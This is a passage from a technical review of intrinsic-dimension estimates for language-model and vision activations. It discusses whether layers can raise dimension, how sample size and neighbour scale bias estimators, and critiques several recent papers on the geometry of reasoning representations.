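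With 10,000 sentences per data set, TwoNN put the four data sets in the right order at every layer of the trained models. The conditions were favourable, because N, the template and the frequency of each word were the same for all four. But the estimates for the most and least varied data sets differed by about 25, while their degrees of freedom differ by only 9, so the estimates are not counts of these data sets' degrees of freedom. This may be because a model can spread 50 alternative words over many directions.

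The distances were probably not comparable either. If each tied group of four words has 50 possible values, there are only 125,000 possible sentences, and a typical sentence has about 12 others in the sample that differ from it in a single group. When all 12 words vary independently, a sentence's closest matches share only three or four words with it. So at equal N, TwoNN uses distances between near-identical sentences in one data set and between very different ones in the other.

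For activations, the researcher can control some of these differences but not all of them.

| Comparison | What to keep equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of one model | Prompts, N, token position and numerical precision | Vector length and the spread of variance over directions |
| Different models | The same, with identical texts | The division of text into tokens, and rounding noise |
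| Different tasks | N after removing duplicates, and the number of answers or problems it covers | Variety of wording and the length of answers |

An advantage of comparing layers is that they all process the same prompts. A researcher can compute both layers' estimates on the same subset of prompts, take the difference, and repeat this for other subsets. The spread of the differences measures the random error, but not whether the two estimates are biased by different amounts.

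### Why a layer cannot raise the pointwise dimension

Schulte and Rügamer object to comparing layers even under these conditions. Their argument starts from the fact that most layers are Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if some fixed number L limits how far it can stretch any distance:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Take a ball of radius r around a point x. After the layer, every point from that ball lies within Lr of f(x). A ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball did. If P is the probability in a ball before the layer and Q the probability in a ball after it, then

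Q(Lr) ≥ P(r)

For a small radius, log(Lr) is negative, so taking logarithms and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

log Q(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log P(r) / (log r + log L)

As r shrinks to zero, log r tends to minus infinity and log L becomes negligible in comparison. The left side then tends to the pointwise dimension after the layer and the right side to the pointwise dimension before it, so the layer cannot raise the dimension. A layer that discards one coordinate of a square leaves a line, which lowers the dimension from two to one. The dimension stays the same if the layer has an inverse that is also Lipschitz.

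Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz. A composition of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, so the result applies to whole networks built from these parts.

The theorem implies that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, but in almost all the studies that Schulte and Rügamer review, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls later. They considered whether the rise could occur because images of different categories lie on separate surfaces. However, the theorem applies to each surface separately, and when they estimated the dimension for single categories in ResNet-34, an image classifier, the values still rose. If the bias were the same in every layer, the estimates could not rise either. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the bias varies between layers and that the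 estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimensions.

### Self-attention and the last token

Self-attention has no single Lipschitz constant L that works for inputs of unlimited size, because it weights other positions by products of activation vectors, so its response to a small change grows with the size of those vectors. A suitable L does exist on a bounded set of inputs, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest restricting the theorem to a bounded set on which every layer is Lipschitz. This restriction is mild, because any finite collection of prompts produces bounded activations.

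They suggest the same remedy for steps that jump abruptly, such as selecting the top few options. Such steps often split the inputs into finitely many regions and are Lipschitz on each. In that case the (Hausdorff) dimension still cannot rise, because the dimension of a finite union is the largest dimension among its pieces.

Using last tokens raises a more serious difficulty. An attention layer computes the last token's new vector from the vectors at all earlier positions, so the theorem relates the new cloud to the cloud of whole sequences, not to the previous cloud of last tokens. For example, each word's vector in a set of two-word prompts might lie anywhere on a line segment. Before attention, the last word's vector varies in one direction. If attention adds part of the first word's vector in a new direction, the last-token cloud becomes two-dimensional. This is consistent with the theorem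 because the cloud of word pairs was already two-dimensional.

The same applies to the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer examined using a special token that summarises the image. This token starts as the same vector for every image, so its first cloud is a single point, and its dimension must rise for the token to carry any information. The objection does not apply to their convolutional networks, where they used the activations of whole layers. In those networks, the rising estimates do conflict with the theorem if they are treated as estimates of the limiting dimension.

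### Why token sequences have dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove the stronger result that the set of possible activations has dimension zero. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable. A deterministic model assigns one activation to each position in each prompt, so the set of activations is also countable, and any countable set has dimension zero.

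The definition of pointwise dimension gives the same answer, zero. Every activation that can occur has some probability c above zero, so a ball of radius r around it has probability at least c, however small r is. The ratio log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images because, in their view, an image approximates a continuous scene and one can blend smoothly between two images, whereas nothing lies between two tokens.

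If the dimension is zero in every layer, the theorem holds trivially for language models and every layer's estimate of the limit is wrong. In practice, no sample comes close to that limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 contains too few of them to show the gaps between individual activations, except in the input layer, where last tokens repeat. The result does not establish what the estimates do measure.

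### Which distances change when the estimate rises

Schulte and Rügamer measured neighbour distances in the last-token clouds of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts for each model from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also ran GRIDE with six pairs of neighbours, from the 1st and 2nd to the 32nd and 64th, and averaged the results. Both the average estimate and the neighbour distances rose in the early layers of all three models.

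In those layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances moves their ratio towards 1, which raises the estimate. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell slightly.

The activation vectors get longer as the neighbour distances grow from layer to layer. The number of coordinates and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly change, so neither can explain the growth in distances.

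But longer vectors alone cannot raise the estimate. If a layer multiplies every activation by 3, every distance also triples and the ratios between distances stay the same. The table shows the difference for a point whose two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11.

| Change made by the layer | New distances | Ratio | Local TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 11 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
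| Multiplies every distance by 3 | 30 and 33 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
| Adds 20 to every distance | 30 and 31 | 1.033 | 30.5 |

A layer adds a new vector to each activation. If the new vectors for two prompts differ by roughly the same amount whether or not the prompts were close before, every squared distance grows by about the same constant. Noise has the same effect on distances, but the added vectors may carry useful information about the context. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that models move last-token activations apart in this way to distinguish one prompt's context from another's. They note that growth in length does not show whether the cloud expands equally in all directions, so they used entropy to check.

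### The link with entropy

Let p be the share of the variance that lies along a principal direction. The entropy of these shares is

S = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all principal directions. If m directions share the variance equally, S equals log m, so e^S is an effective number of directions. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy rises and falls across the layers in a pattern strikingly similar to that of the GRIDE estimates. They found the same resemblance in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Entropy can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem, because it measures how evenly the variance is spread and not how many directions exist.

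One would expect this link at a finite distance, because a direction contributes to a nearest-neighbour estimate only if the data vary along it by an amount comparable to the distance between neighbours. When a layer spreads the variance more evenly across directions, more of them meet this condition, and both the entropy and the estimate go up.

The evidence that linear spread explains the estimates is that the curves look similar, but other results suggest it is not the whole explanation. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, TwoNN's estimates fell, while the number of principal directions needed to cover 99% of the variance rose. This number also correlated strongly with the compressed file size of the text in seven of nine models, but TwoNN's estimate did not correlate significantly with file size in any of them.

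These results do not refute the link with entropy, because counting directions up to 99% of the variance gives much more weight to weak directions than entropy does. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and 900 others share the rest equally. The count is 811, but the effective number of directions from entropy is only 2.7. Ten equal directions would give 10 on both measures. Shuffling could therefore raise the count while lowering the entropy. Comparing the entropy of shuffled and ordinary text would show whether it does.

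### A reply based on finite-scale dimension

The theorem and the published estimates do not conflict if the estimates describe the finite-scale dimension. This is an interpretation of the estimates, not an experimental result.

For example, 1,000 points scattered evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001 have a true dimension of 2. Along the strip, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0005 away, which is five times the width, so the points look almost as if they lay on a line. A linear layer can then multiply the width by some factor and leave the length unchanged. The estimates in the table are calculated for the likelihood form of TwoNN.

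| Factor applied to the width | New width | True dimension | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

The map and its inverse are both Lipschitz with L equal to the factor, so the true dimension cannot change. The estimate nearly doubles because the map stretches a narrow direction to the distance at which TwoNN measures. Collecting 100,000 points from the unstretched strip would also raise its estimate, to 1.9.

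The theorem allows this because it concerns only the limit of radius zero, where a fixed stretching factor has no effect. The factor does strongly affect estimates made at a finite distance. A rise in the estimates across early layers can therefore reflect a real change in the geometry of the activations, even if the limiting dimension stays constant or falls.

The widened strip holds the same information as the narrow one, and a later linear layer could narrow it again. A higher finite-scale dimension therefore shows that more directions vary noticeably at the measured distance, but showing that the network has computed anything new requires other evidence.

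### The layerwise peak as a sign of abstraction

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues give the most developed interpretation of the rise and fall. They studied five 32-layer language models, using samples of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, from three collections of text. The GRIDE estimates peaked in the middle of every model. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. They propose that the models complete their first full analysis of grammar and meaning during this phase.

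Their controls link the peak to learned structure. When they shuffled the tokens of the texts, the estimates stayed low in all layers. In Pythia, the peak also grew during training. They used the same neighbour order k for ordinary and shuffled text in only three of the 15 combinations of model and text collection. In Llama, for example, they used k = 32 for ordinary novels and k = 128 for shuffled ones. The different orders are unlikely to explain the gap between ordinary and shuffled text, because it also appeared for the novels in OPT and Pythia, where k was equal.

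For several tests that did not use an estimate of dimension, they trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read particular properties from each layer's activations. Information about sentence length and the words in the sentence declined through the peak. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, or a word that makes no sense in its context, reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. OPT is a useful check because its peak comes late, and both changes came late too. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their full accuracy within the peak.

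Cheng and colleagues also compared neighbours between layers. For each point, they found its nearest neighbour in one layer and that neighbour's distance rank in another. They then multiplied the average rank by 2/N. The result is near 0 if the first layer predicts the neighbours in the second, and near 1 if it gives no information about them. This measure uses only ranks, so uniform rescaling does not affect it. Neighbours at the peak predicted neighbours in the input layer poorly, but predicted those at the peaks of other models well. Some layers outside the peaks also matched between models.

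The evidence on performance is weaker. Models whose peak began earlier predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. Peak height had a correlation of −0.46 with the error, which was not significant at the 5% level. Both correlations are based on 15 points, three from each of five models, so there are fewer than 15 independent cases.

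The brain study by Cheng and colleagues provides newer support. Across the layers of six language models, the estimated dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how well a layer predicted brain scans, and of −0.63 with the error in predicting the next token. Linear measures of dimension gave weaker results than GRIDE, which again suggests that GRIDE picks up something they miss. Training models to predict brain activity raised both their estimated dimension and the amount of information about meaning in their activations, but this doesn't show that the higher dimension caused the increase in information.

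Other researchers have linked meaning to low dimension. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues report that Valeriani and colleagues found that crucial information about meaning came together in image and protein models while the dimension was falling. They suggest that differences in method may explain part of the contrast, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Zhang and colleagues also interpret a dip in the middle layers as abstraction. If a peak and a dip can both indicate abstraction, the shape of the curve alone cannot establish it, so the evidence must come from the probes and transfer tests.

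### What each side must concede

Researchers who interpret the peak as abstraction cannot claim that the limiting dimension rises there. They also cannot treat the peak's height as a number of features, because Lee and colleagues found a gap of 25 between data sets only 9 degrees of freedom apart. A linear map can create or remove a peak without changing the information in a layer, so a peak without supporting tests is not evidence of abstraction. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues leave open whether the link is causal and propose testing it by removing layers or limiting their dimension.

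Schulte and Rügamer have shown that the estimates do not track the limiting dimension, but not that comparisons between layers are meaningless. They accept that patterns so consistent across independently trained networks reflect an important geometric property. Their theorem does not affect the results from probes and transfer tests, and it does not directly apply to the last-token clouds used in most language-model studies. Their proposal that the estimates reflect the spread of variance is plausible, but it is based on curves that look similar.

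Running the variance-matched Gaussian control on every layer would test that proposal. If the control produces the same peak, the spread of variance is enough to explain it. If not, the layers where the two curves differ would be the ones where other structure matters.

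## Judging published dimensions of reasoning representations

Studies of reasoning differ in what they count as one point, how many points are in each cloud and how large a neighbourhood the estimator uses, so their dimensions are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and *The Geometry of Thought* all use the tokens that a model generates while answering. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) uses the last token of multiple-choice questions. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studies Huginn-3.5B, a model that works through a problem in internal vectors before it writes any text.

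In the table, "not stated" means the paper's description of its method omits the detail, and a dash means the detail is still unconfirmed.

| Study | One point | N in one cloud | Estimator and neighbours | Scale sweep or control | Reported dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One generated token | At most 1,500; exact number not stated | Pooled maximum likelihood, k = 20 | Not stated | Dip in the middle layers; values only in graphs |
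| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of one prompt | 872 to 7,600, depending on the task | Maximum likelihood, k = 12 to 24; TwoNN; GRIDE, orders 20 and 40 | No sweep or synthetic control stated | About 5 to 37 |
| Ma and colleagues | One generated token | Length of one answer, up to 15,000; actual numbers not stated | TLE, k = 20 | Shuffled, shortened and non-reasoning answers; no sweep stated | Often below 10 |
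| Du and colleagues | Probably one token at one thinking step | Probably the length of one answer | – | – | Higher for correct answers; values in graphs |
| *The Geometry of Thought* | One generated token, final layer | –; more than 25,000 answers in all | Levina–Bickel maximum likelihood; k – | – | About 20 to 25 |

### A dip in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base. The model answered 50 GSM8K questions in at most 30 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token. They recorded the activation used to predict each token, which gave at most 1,500 points. With that many points and k = 20, the neighbours are about as far away as TwoNN's would be with 150 points. The pooled formula avoids the upward bias of the plain average.

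The estimate dips in the middle layers. Every layer contains the same tokens, so N and k are the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues report the same dip in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT, although it is broad and irregular in Gemma. The dip is therefore probably a repeatable feature of this measurement.

Its statistical error is harder to judge. The usual formula gives 0.6% for 1,500 points, but it assumes the points are independent, and these come from only 50 answers. A jackknife would give a more realistic figure by recomputing the curve with each question left out in turn and calculating the error from the variation among the 50 curves.

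A real dip in the estimate can occur without the activations varying in fewer directions. Each answer supplies at most 30 tokens, and each ball contains 20 neighbours. If the middle layers place tokens from the same answer close together, most of a token's neighbours will come from its own answer. The ball then covers about two-thirds of that answer's tokens, which makes the estimate far too low.

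If all 1,500 tokens belonged to one 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the estimate would be about 15, but it would be about 7 if they formed 50 well-separated clouds of the same kind, with 30 tokens each. A layer could therefore halve the estimate by grouping tokens by question, without reducing the number of directions in which the tokens of an answer vary.

Counting how many of a token's neighbours at each layer come from the same answer would help test this explanation. It would be cleaner to take one token from each of 1,500 questions, which is possible because GSM8K has about 8,500.

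The 30-token limit also restricts what the cloud represents, because 30 tokens are roughly 20 words and many answers would stop before the main calculation. In their separate analysis of attention heads, Zhang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens on 10 questions. Estimating the dimension for later parts of those longer answers, and for ordinary text without a problem to solve, would show whether the dip is related to reasoning.

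### The evidence for abstract rules

Zhang and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign of abstract rules, and their main evidence comes from short word patterns. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but share no words.

| Measurement | Text | Vectors | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Answers to GSM8K questions | Activations | At most 1,500 tokens |
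| Similarity between vocabularies | Word patterns | Activations at the last position | 300 sequences per vocabulary |
| Classifier for the pattern | Word patterns | The vector that each layer adds | 120 sequences per vocabulary |

They trained a classifier to recognise six patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It was most accurate in the middle layers, where a separate classifier was less accurate at identifying the last visible word. This is good evidence that the vectors added by these layers contain information about the pattern that does not depend on the words.

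The similarity measure, which compares how the two vocabularies' activations are arranged, also rose in the middle layers. It is weaker evidence than the classifier, whose patterns all have the same length. The similarity measure's patterns include both three-word and four-word sequences, so the arrangements may match partly because the model represents sequence length.

Neither experiment explains the dip, which was measured on different text. The classifier also used the vectors each layer adds, while the dimension describes the accumulated activations. Zhang and colleagues could connect the results by estimating the dimension on a much larger set of word patterns and checking whether it falls in the layers where the classifier succeeds.

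They also disabled attention heads in Gemma3-12B-IT, and accuracy on GSM8K fell most when the disabled heads were those that, by their measure, combined information from several components. They chose these heads without using the intrinsic dimension, so the result is evidence that the heads matter, whatever causes the dip in intrinsic dimension.

### Three estimators on multiple-choice questions

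Joshi and colleagues studied 28 models. For each multiple-choice question, they used the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the letter of the answer. Each question therefore gives one point, which avoids most of the dependence between tokens of the same answer.

The next table gives N for nine of their ten natural-language tasks. The tenth, COLD, has 1,000 questions about causes and effects. The third column gives the number of points at which TwoNN would reach as far as GRIDE does with orders 20 and 40. The last column averages the final-layer values Joshi and colleagues list for 19 models. These values describe the vectors that the last layer's small network adds. The researchers probably computed them with GRIDE, their main estimator.

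| Task | N | Points for TwoNN with the same reach | Average dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | 7,600 | 380 | 19.8 |
| MMLU, humanities | 4,705 | 235 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 3,242 | 162 | 17.7 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 3,077 | 154 | 17.7 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 3,018 | 151 | 16.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 1,066 | 53 | 17.4 |
| CoLA, grammar | 1,043 | 52 | 14.9 |
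| COPA, causes and effects | 1,000 | 50 | 19.2 |
| SST2, film reviews | 872 | 44 | 17.1 |

The average dimensions do not simply follow N, but differences in sample size could still change which of two close averages is higher. AG News has an average less than 1 above COPA's, and it has 7.6 times as many questions. For Capelli's molecule, a 7.6-fold increase in N over a similar range raised the estimate by about 2.5. Using 872 questions from every task would remove this source of error.

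Joshi and colleagues report similar trends across layers for maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE, but they do not claim that the estimates agree in value. Close agreement would be surprising, since TwoNN uses only the first two neighbours and GRIDE goes out to the 40th, which is about 22% farther away than the second in a 15-dimensional cloud. The team also ran maximum likelihood with both pooling rules. Averaged over k = 12 to 24, the plain average exceeds the pooled estimate by about 7% even on ideal data.

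The paper's log-likelihood for GRIDE multiplies one term by n2 − n1 + 1, but the correct factor is n2 − n1 − 1. This may only be a misprint. If the code used the printed factor, GRIDE's estimates would be about 15% too high, but the shape of the curve would hardly change.

### Why the dimension rises from the first layer

Joshi and colleagues emphasise a curve that rises, peaks in the middle layers and then falls. It shows the dimension of the vectors that each layer's small network adds. The dimension of the accumulated activations changes more smoothly.

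Part of the rise comes from the prompts, which all end with "Answer:". The last token is therefore the same for every question, and its cloud starts as a single point, like that of the summary token in a vision transformer. Since the dimension must then rise in any model that uses the question, the height and position of the peak are more informative than the rise.

Joshi and colleagues compared the peak with the layer where the correct answer emerges. They converted each layer's accumulated activation directly into a prediction and measured its accuracy. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, accuracy rose most sharply after the peak. They describe this link as a correlation and do not claim that the change in dimension causes the decision.

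It is unclear whether the peak indicates successful reasoning. Joshi and colleagues state that it appears only where accuracy clearly exceeds the baseline, but they also report it in all their natural-language experiments, including those with GPT-2 models that perform at or near chance on most of the tasks. Counting peaks among successful and unsuccessful models would show which statement is correct.

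### Comparisons between models

For a single task, Joshi and colleagues gave every model the same questions, so N is the same for all models. Their dimension estimates show no consistent effect of instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests.

| Original and tuned model | Tasks with a lower dimension after tuning | Tasks with a higher dimension after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Chat | 0 | 9 |
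| Llama 2 13B and Chat | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B and Instruct | 9 | 0 |

Some of these differences are large. On COPA, the estimate is 22.5 for Llama 3 8B and 15.4 for its tuned version, while GRIDE's formula gives a random error of less than 0.2. The actual error is larger because the balls overlap, but probably not large enough to explain a gap of 7. Differences in shape or noise could still explain the gap.

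Joshi and colleagues also tested whether better models have a lower final-layer dimension. Among the six Llama models, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy was negative on all nine tasks, ranging from −0.14 to −0.94. With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.89 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for SST2 was. When they included all models that performed above the baseline, the ordinary correlation ranged from −0.81 to 0.25. They conclude that the final-layer dimension is a very weak guide to performance.

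Their broader claim is that the estimates, between about 5 and 37, are far below the hundreds or thousands of coordinates in each activation. Underestimation alone cannot explain such a large difference. For 1,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 4,096 coordinates, GRIDE with orders 20 and 40 would give about 240, so the activations must be spread much less evenly than this cloud. They could still have many more than 37 dimensions, since estimates can be well below the true dimension. Doimo's 50-dimensional cube, for example, had an estimate of 30.

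### Reasoning states and vocabulary embeddings

Ma and colleagues compare a model's vocabulary embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the input, with its activations during an answer. They report that the intrinsic dimension is often below ten for the activations and close to the number of coordinates for the embeddings. They interpret the difference as evidence that reasoning compresses a rich representation into a few dimensions.

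Both estimates come from TLE, the tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator, with k = 20. TLE uses the distances among a point's neighbours as well as their distances from the point itself, so it gets more information from a small neighbourhood. A figure caption wrongly expands TLE as a two-nearest-neighbour estimator.

An answer has one point per token, up to 15,000, while a vocabulary often has more than 100,000 entries. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap between a dimension of ten and one of several thousand. But successive tokens in an answer also share a topic and most of their context, while vocabulary entries are unrelated words. Activations from unrelated texts, taken at the same layer and with the same N, would make a better comparison.

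The high value for the vocabulary also needs a control. For 150,000 vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 4,096 coordinates, maximum likelihood with k = 20 would estimate only about 400 dimensions. TLE may behave differently in very high dimensions, so the published value is not necessarily wrong. Running TLE on synthetic datasets of the same size would show whether it can recover a dimension in the thousands.

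Answer length is a more serious problem when Ma and colleagues compare models. They let every model write up to 15,000 tokens, but the answers can still differ greatly in length. If one model writes 200 tokens and another writes 5,000, the second point cloud has 25 times as many points, and this difference in N alone could change the estimated intrinsic dimension. Taking 200 random tokens from each answer would make N equal.

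The same difficulty may affect their test of conceptual variety. They started with one type of question, added others until they had thirteen, and found that the dimension increased. If they pooled the tokens at each stage, N increased along with the variety. Using the same number of tokens at every stage would separate the two effects.

### The reasoning score and its controls

Ma and colleagues combine the two dimensions with a third quantity, the information volume V:

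score = log(D_world) · V / e^(0.1·D_stim)

Here D_world is the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings and D_stim is the dimension measured during answers. A sampling error that raises D_stim by 3 lowers the score by 26%.

V depends on answer length and on the size of the activations. Its formula is

V = ½ log det(I + (D/T) ZZᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, D is the number of coordinates, T is the number of tokens, and the columns of Z are the activations after subtracting their mean. T tokens can vary in at most T − 1 directions, and each direction with non-zero variance increases V. For independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates and variance 1 in each, V is about 1,100 with 200 tokens and 8,700 with 2,000.

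Multiplying all activations by 3 adds about 1.1 to V for every direction with substantial variance, but doesn't change the geometry of the activations. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, so this effect could explain at least part of the increase in V that Ma and colleagues found in deeper layers. They interpret the increase as a gain in relevant information.

Ma and colleagues' score has a rank correlation above 0.9 with results on every benchmark they examined. But larger models tend to perform better, and they usually have more coordinates, which increases V directly and also increases D_world if the embeddings have nearly full dimension. To show that the score measures the quality of reasoning, Ma and colleagues would need to compare it with simpler predictors, such as the number of coordinates and the average answer length.

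Their controls do not resolve these problems. One shuffles the order of tokens within a trajectory before computing the dimension and V. Both depend only on the set of activation vectors, so shuffling cannot change either. Another control shortens the answers. They state that the controls failed to reproduce the stable, compact structure. If that includes the shortened answers, the result depends on answer length. Otherwise, they need to report the shortened answers separately.

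### Correct and incorrect latent thoughts

In Huginn-3.5B, a latent thought is a table of vectors with one row for each token of the answer. The model starts with random noise, updates the table 32 times by default, and then converts the last version into text. Du and colleagues compared thoughts that led to correct answers with thoughts that led to incorrect ones on SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks.

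The reported intrinsic dimension is consistently higher for correct thoughts than for incorrect ones. The difference is small in the early steps and becomes clearer later. Large changes early on are unsurprising because every trajectory begins as random noise.

If each latent thought forms its own cloud, N equals the number of tokens in the answer. TwoNN would then have a random error of about 14% for a 50-token answer. Averaging over many answers reduces this error but not any bias from unequal lengths. For Capelli's molecule, doubling N raised the estimate by about 0.8. So if correct and incorrect answers differ in length, their estimated dimensions could differ even if their geometry is the same.

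Another result in the paper suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Correct thoughts had a higher nearest-neighbour estimate but a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors occupy. Longer answers would normally increase both, so length alone is unlikely to have raised one and lowered the other.

Du and colleagues computed these averages from all samples in each data set. Easy problems supply more of the correct answers and hard problems more of the incorrect ones, so the difference between the averages may also partly reflect which problems are in each group. For their visual examples, they sampled 100 trajectories per problem and selected problems with both correct and incorrect answers. Repeating the dimension estimate on correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, with the same number of tokens from each answer, would address both length and difficulty.

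They also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the latent thoughts. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, was close to 1.0 on SVAMP and about 0.8 on MBPP. This is much stronger evidence that the thoughts contain information about correctness, but it does not show that the classifier uses intrinsic dimension. Answer length could also contribute to the classifier's success.

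### Subject and model size

*The Geometry of Thought* compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on law, science, programming and mathematics. It reports a range of 20 to 25 dimensions and describes this as a universal property of reasoning.

Representations with similar estimates can have different dimensions. With 1,000 points, Gaussian clouds of about 27 to 36 dimensions would give TwoNN-type estimates between 20 and 25. Plotting the estimate over several neighbour orders, with the same number of points for every subject and model, would be a stronger test.

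The paper's evidence that model size changes legal reasoning comes mainly from a linear measure, the number of principal directions needed to explain 95% of the variance.

| Subject | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

The value 501 appears three times, so it may be a ceiling set by the number of samples or by the software. If so, the unchanged result for mathematics would be uninformative, and the fall for law could be larger than reported. Repeating the count with more samples would reveal a ceiling.

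The paper also reports that, in law, the ratio of this linear dimension to the local dimension falls from about 10 to about 1. If the local dimension is 20 to 25, the ratio should start between 20 and 25 and end between 11 and 14. The ratio may use a different local measure, but the three reported results are inconsistent as described.

The paper also reports an average cosine of about −0.4 between one step of the trajectory and the next, which it describes as an oscillation common to all reasoning. Independent random points would give a similar value, about −0.5, because a step back towards the average usually follows a step away from it. The measured value therefore suggests that final-layer activations do not follow a smooth path from token to token, so any error from the relation between successive tokens is probably small here.

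### A dimension of model parameters

Some papers use "intrinsic dimension" for the number of independent directions in which training must adjust a model's parameters to reach a chosen level of performance. Researchers find it by restricting training to a small subspace and enlarging it until the model reaches that level. This method does not use distances between neighbouring activations.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) appears to use the term for the parameter dimension. A reduction in that dimension would mean that a task is easier to learn through a restricted parameter update. It would neither confirm a dip in the dimension of activations nor conflict with a rise.

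### Sorting the claims

Some of the claims need an accurate dimension, others need only a fair comparison, and some rest on evidence that does not involve dimension.

| Claim | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations do not spread evenly over all coordinates | Supported | Evenly spread clouds would give much higher estimates |
| Middle layers contain word patterns that do not depend on vocabulary | Supported | Classifiers transfer between vocabularies |
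| Latent thoughts contain information about correctness | Supported on two data sets | A classifier predicts correctness |
| The estimate for generated tokens dips in the middle layers | Supported only as a comparison | N and k are equal, but grouping by answer could cause the dip |
| The estimate for multiple-choice prompts peaks in the middle layers | Supported only as a comparison | Three estimators agree in shape |
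| Correct latent thoughts have a higher dimension | Supported only as a comparison, if lengths and problems match | Either difference could change the estimate |
| The dip shows that words become abstract rules | Not supported by the reported evidence | The dip and the rule tests use different text |
| Reasoning has fewer than ten dimensions | Not supported by the reported evidence | There is no scale sweep, and answer length varies |
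| The combined score measures the quality of reasoning | Not supported by the reported evidence | Model size and answer length also affect the score |
| Reasoning has 20 to 25 dimensions in every subject | Not supported by the reported evidence | Clouds of clearly different dimension can give estimates in this range |
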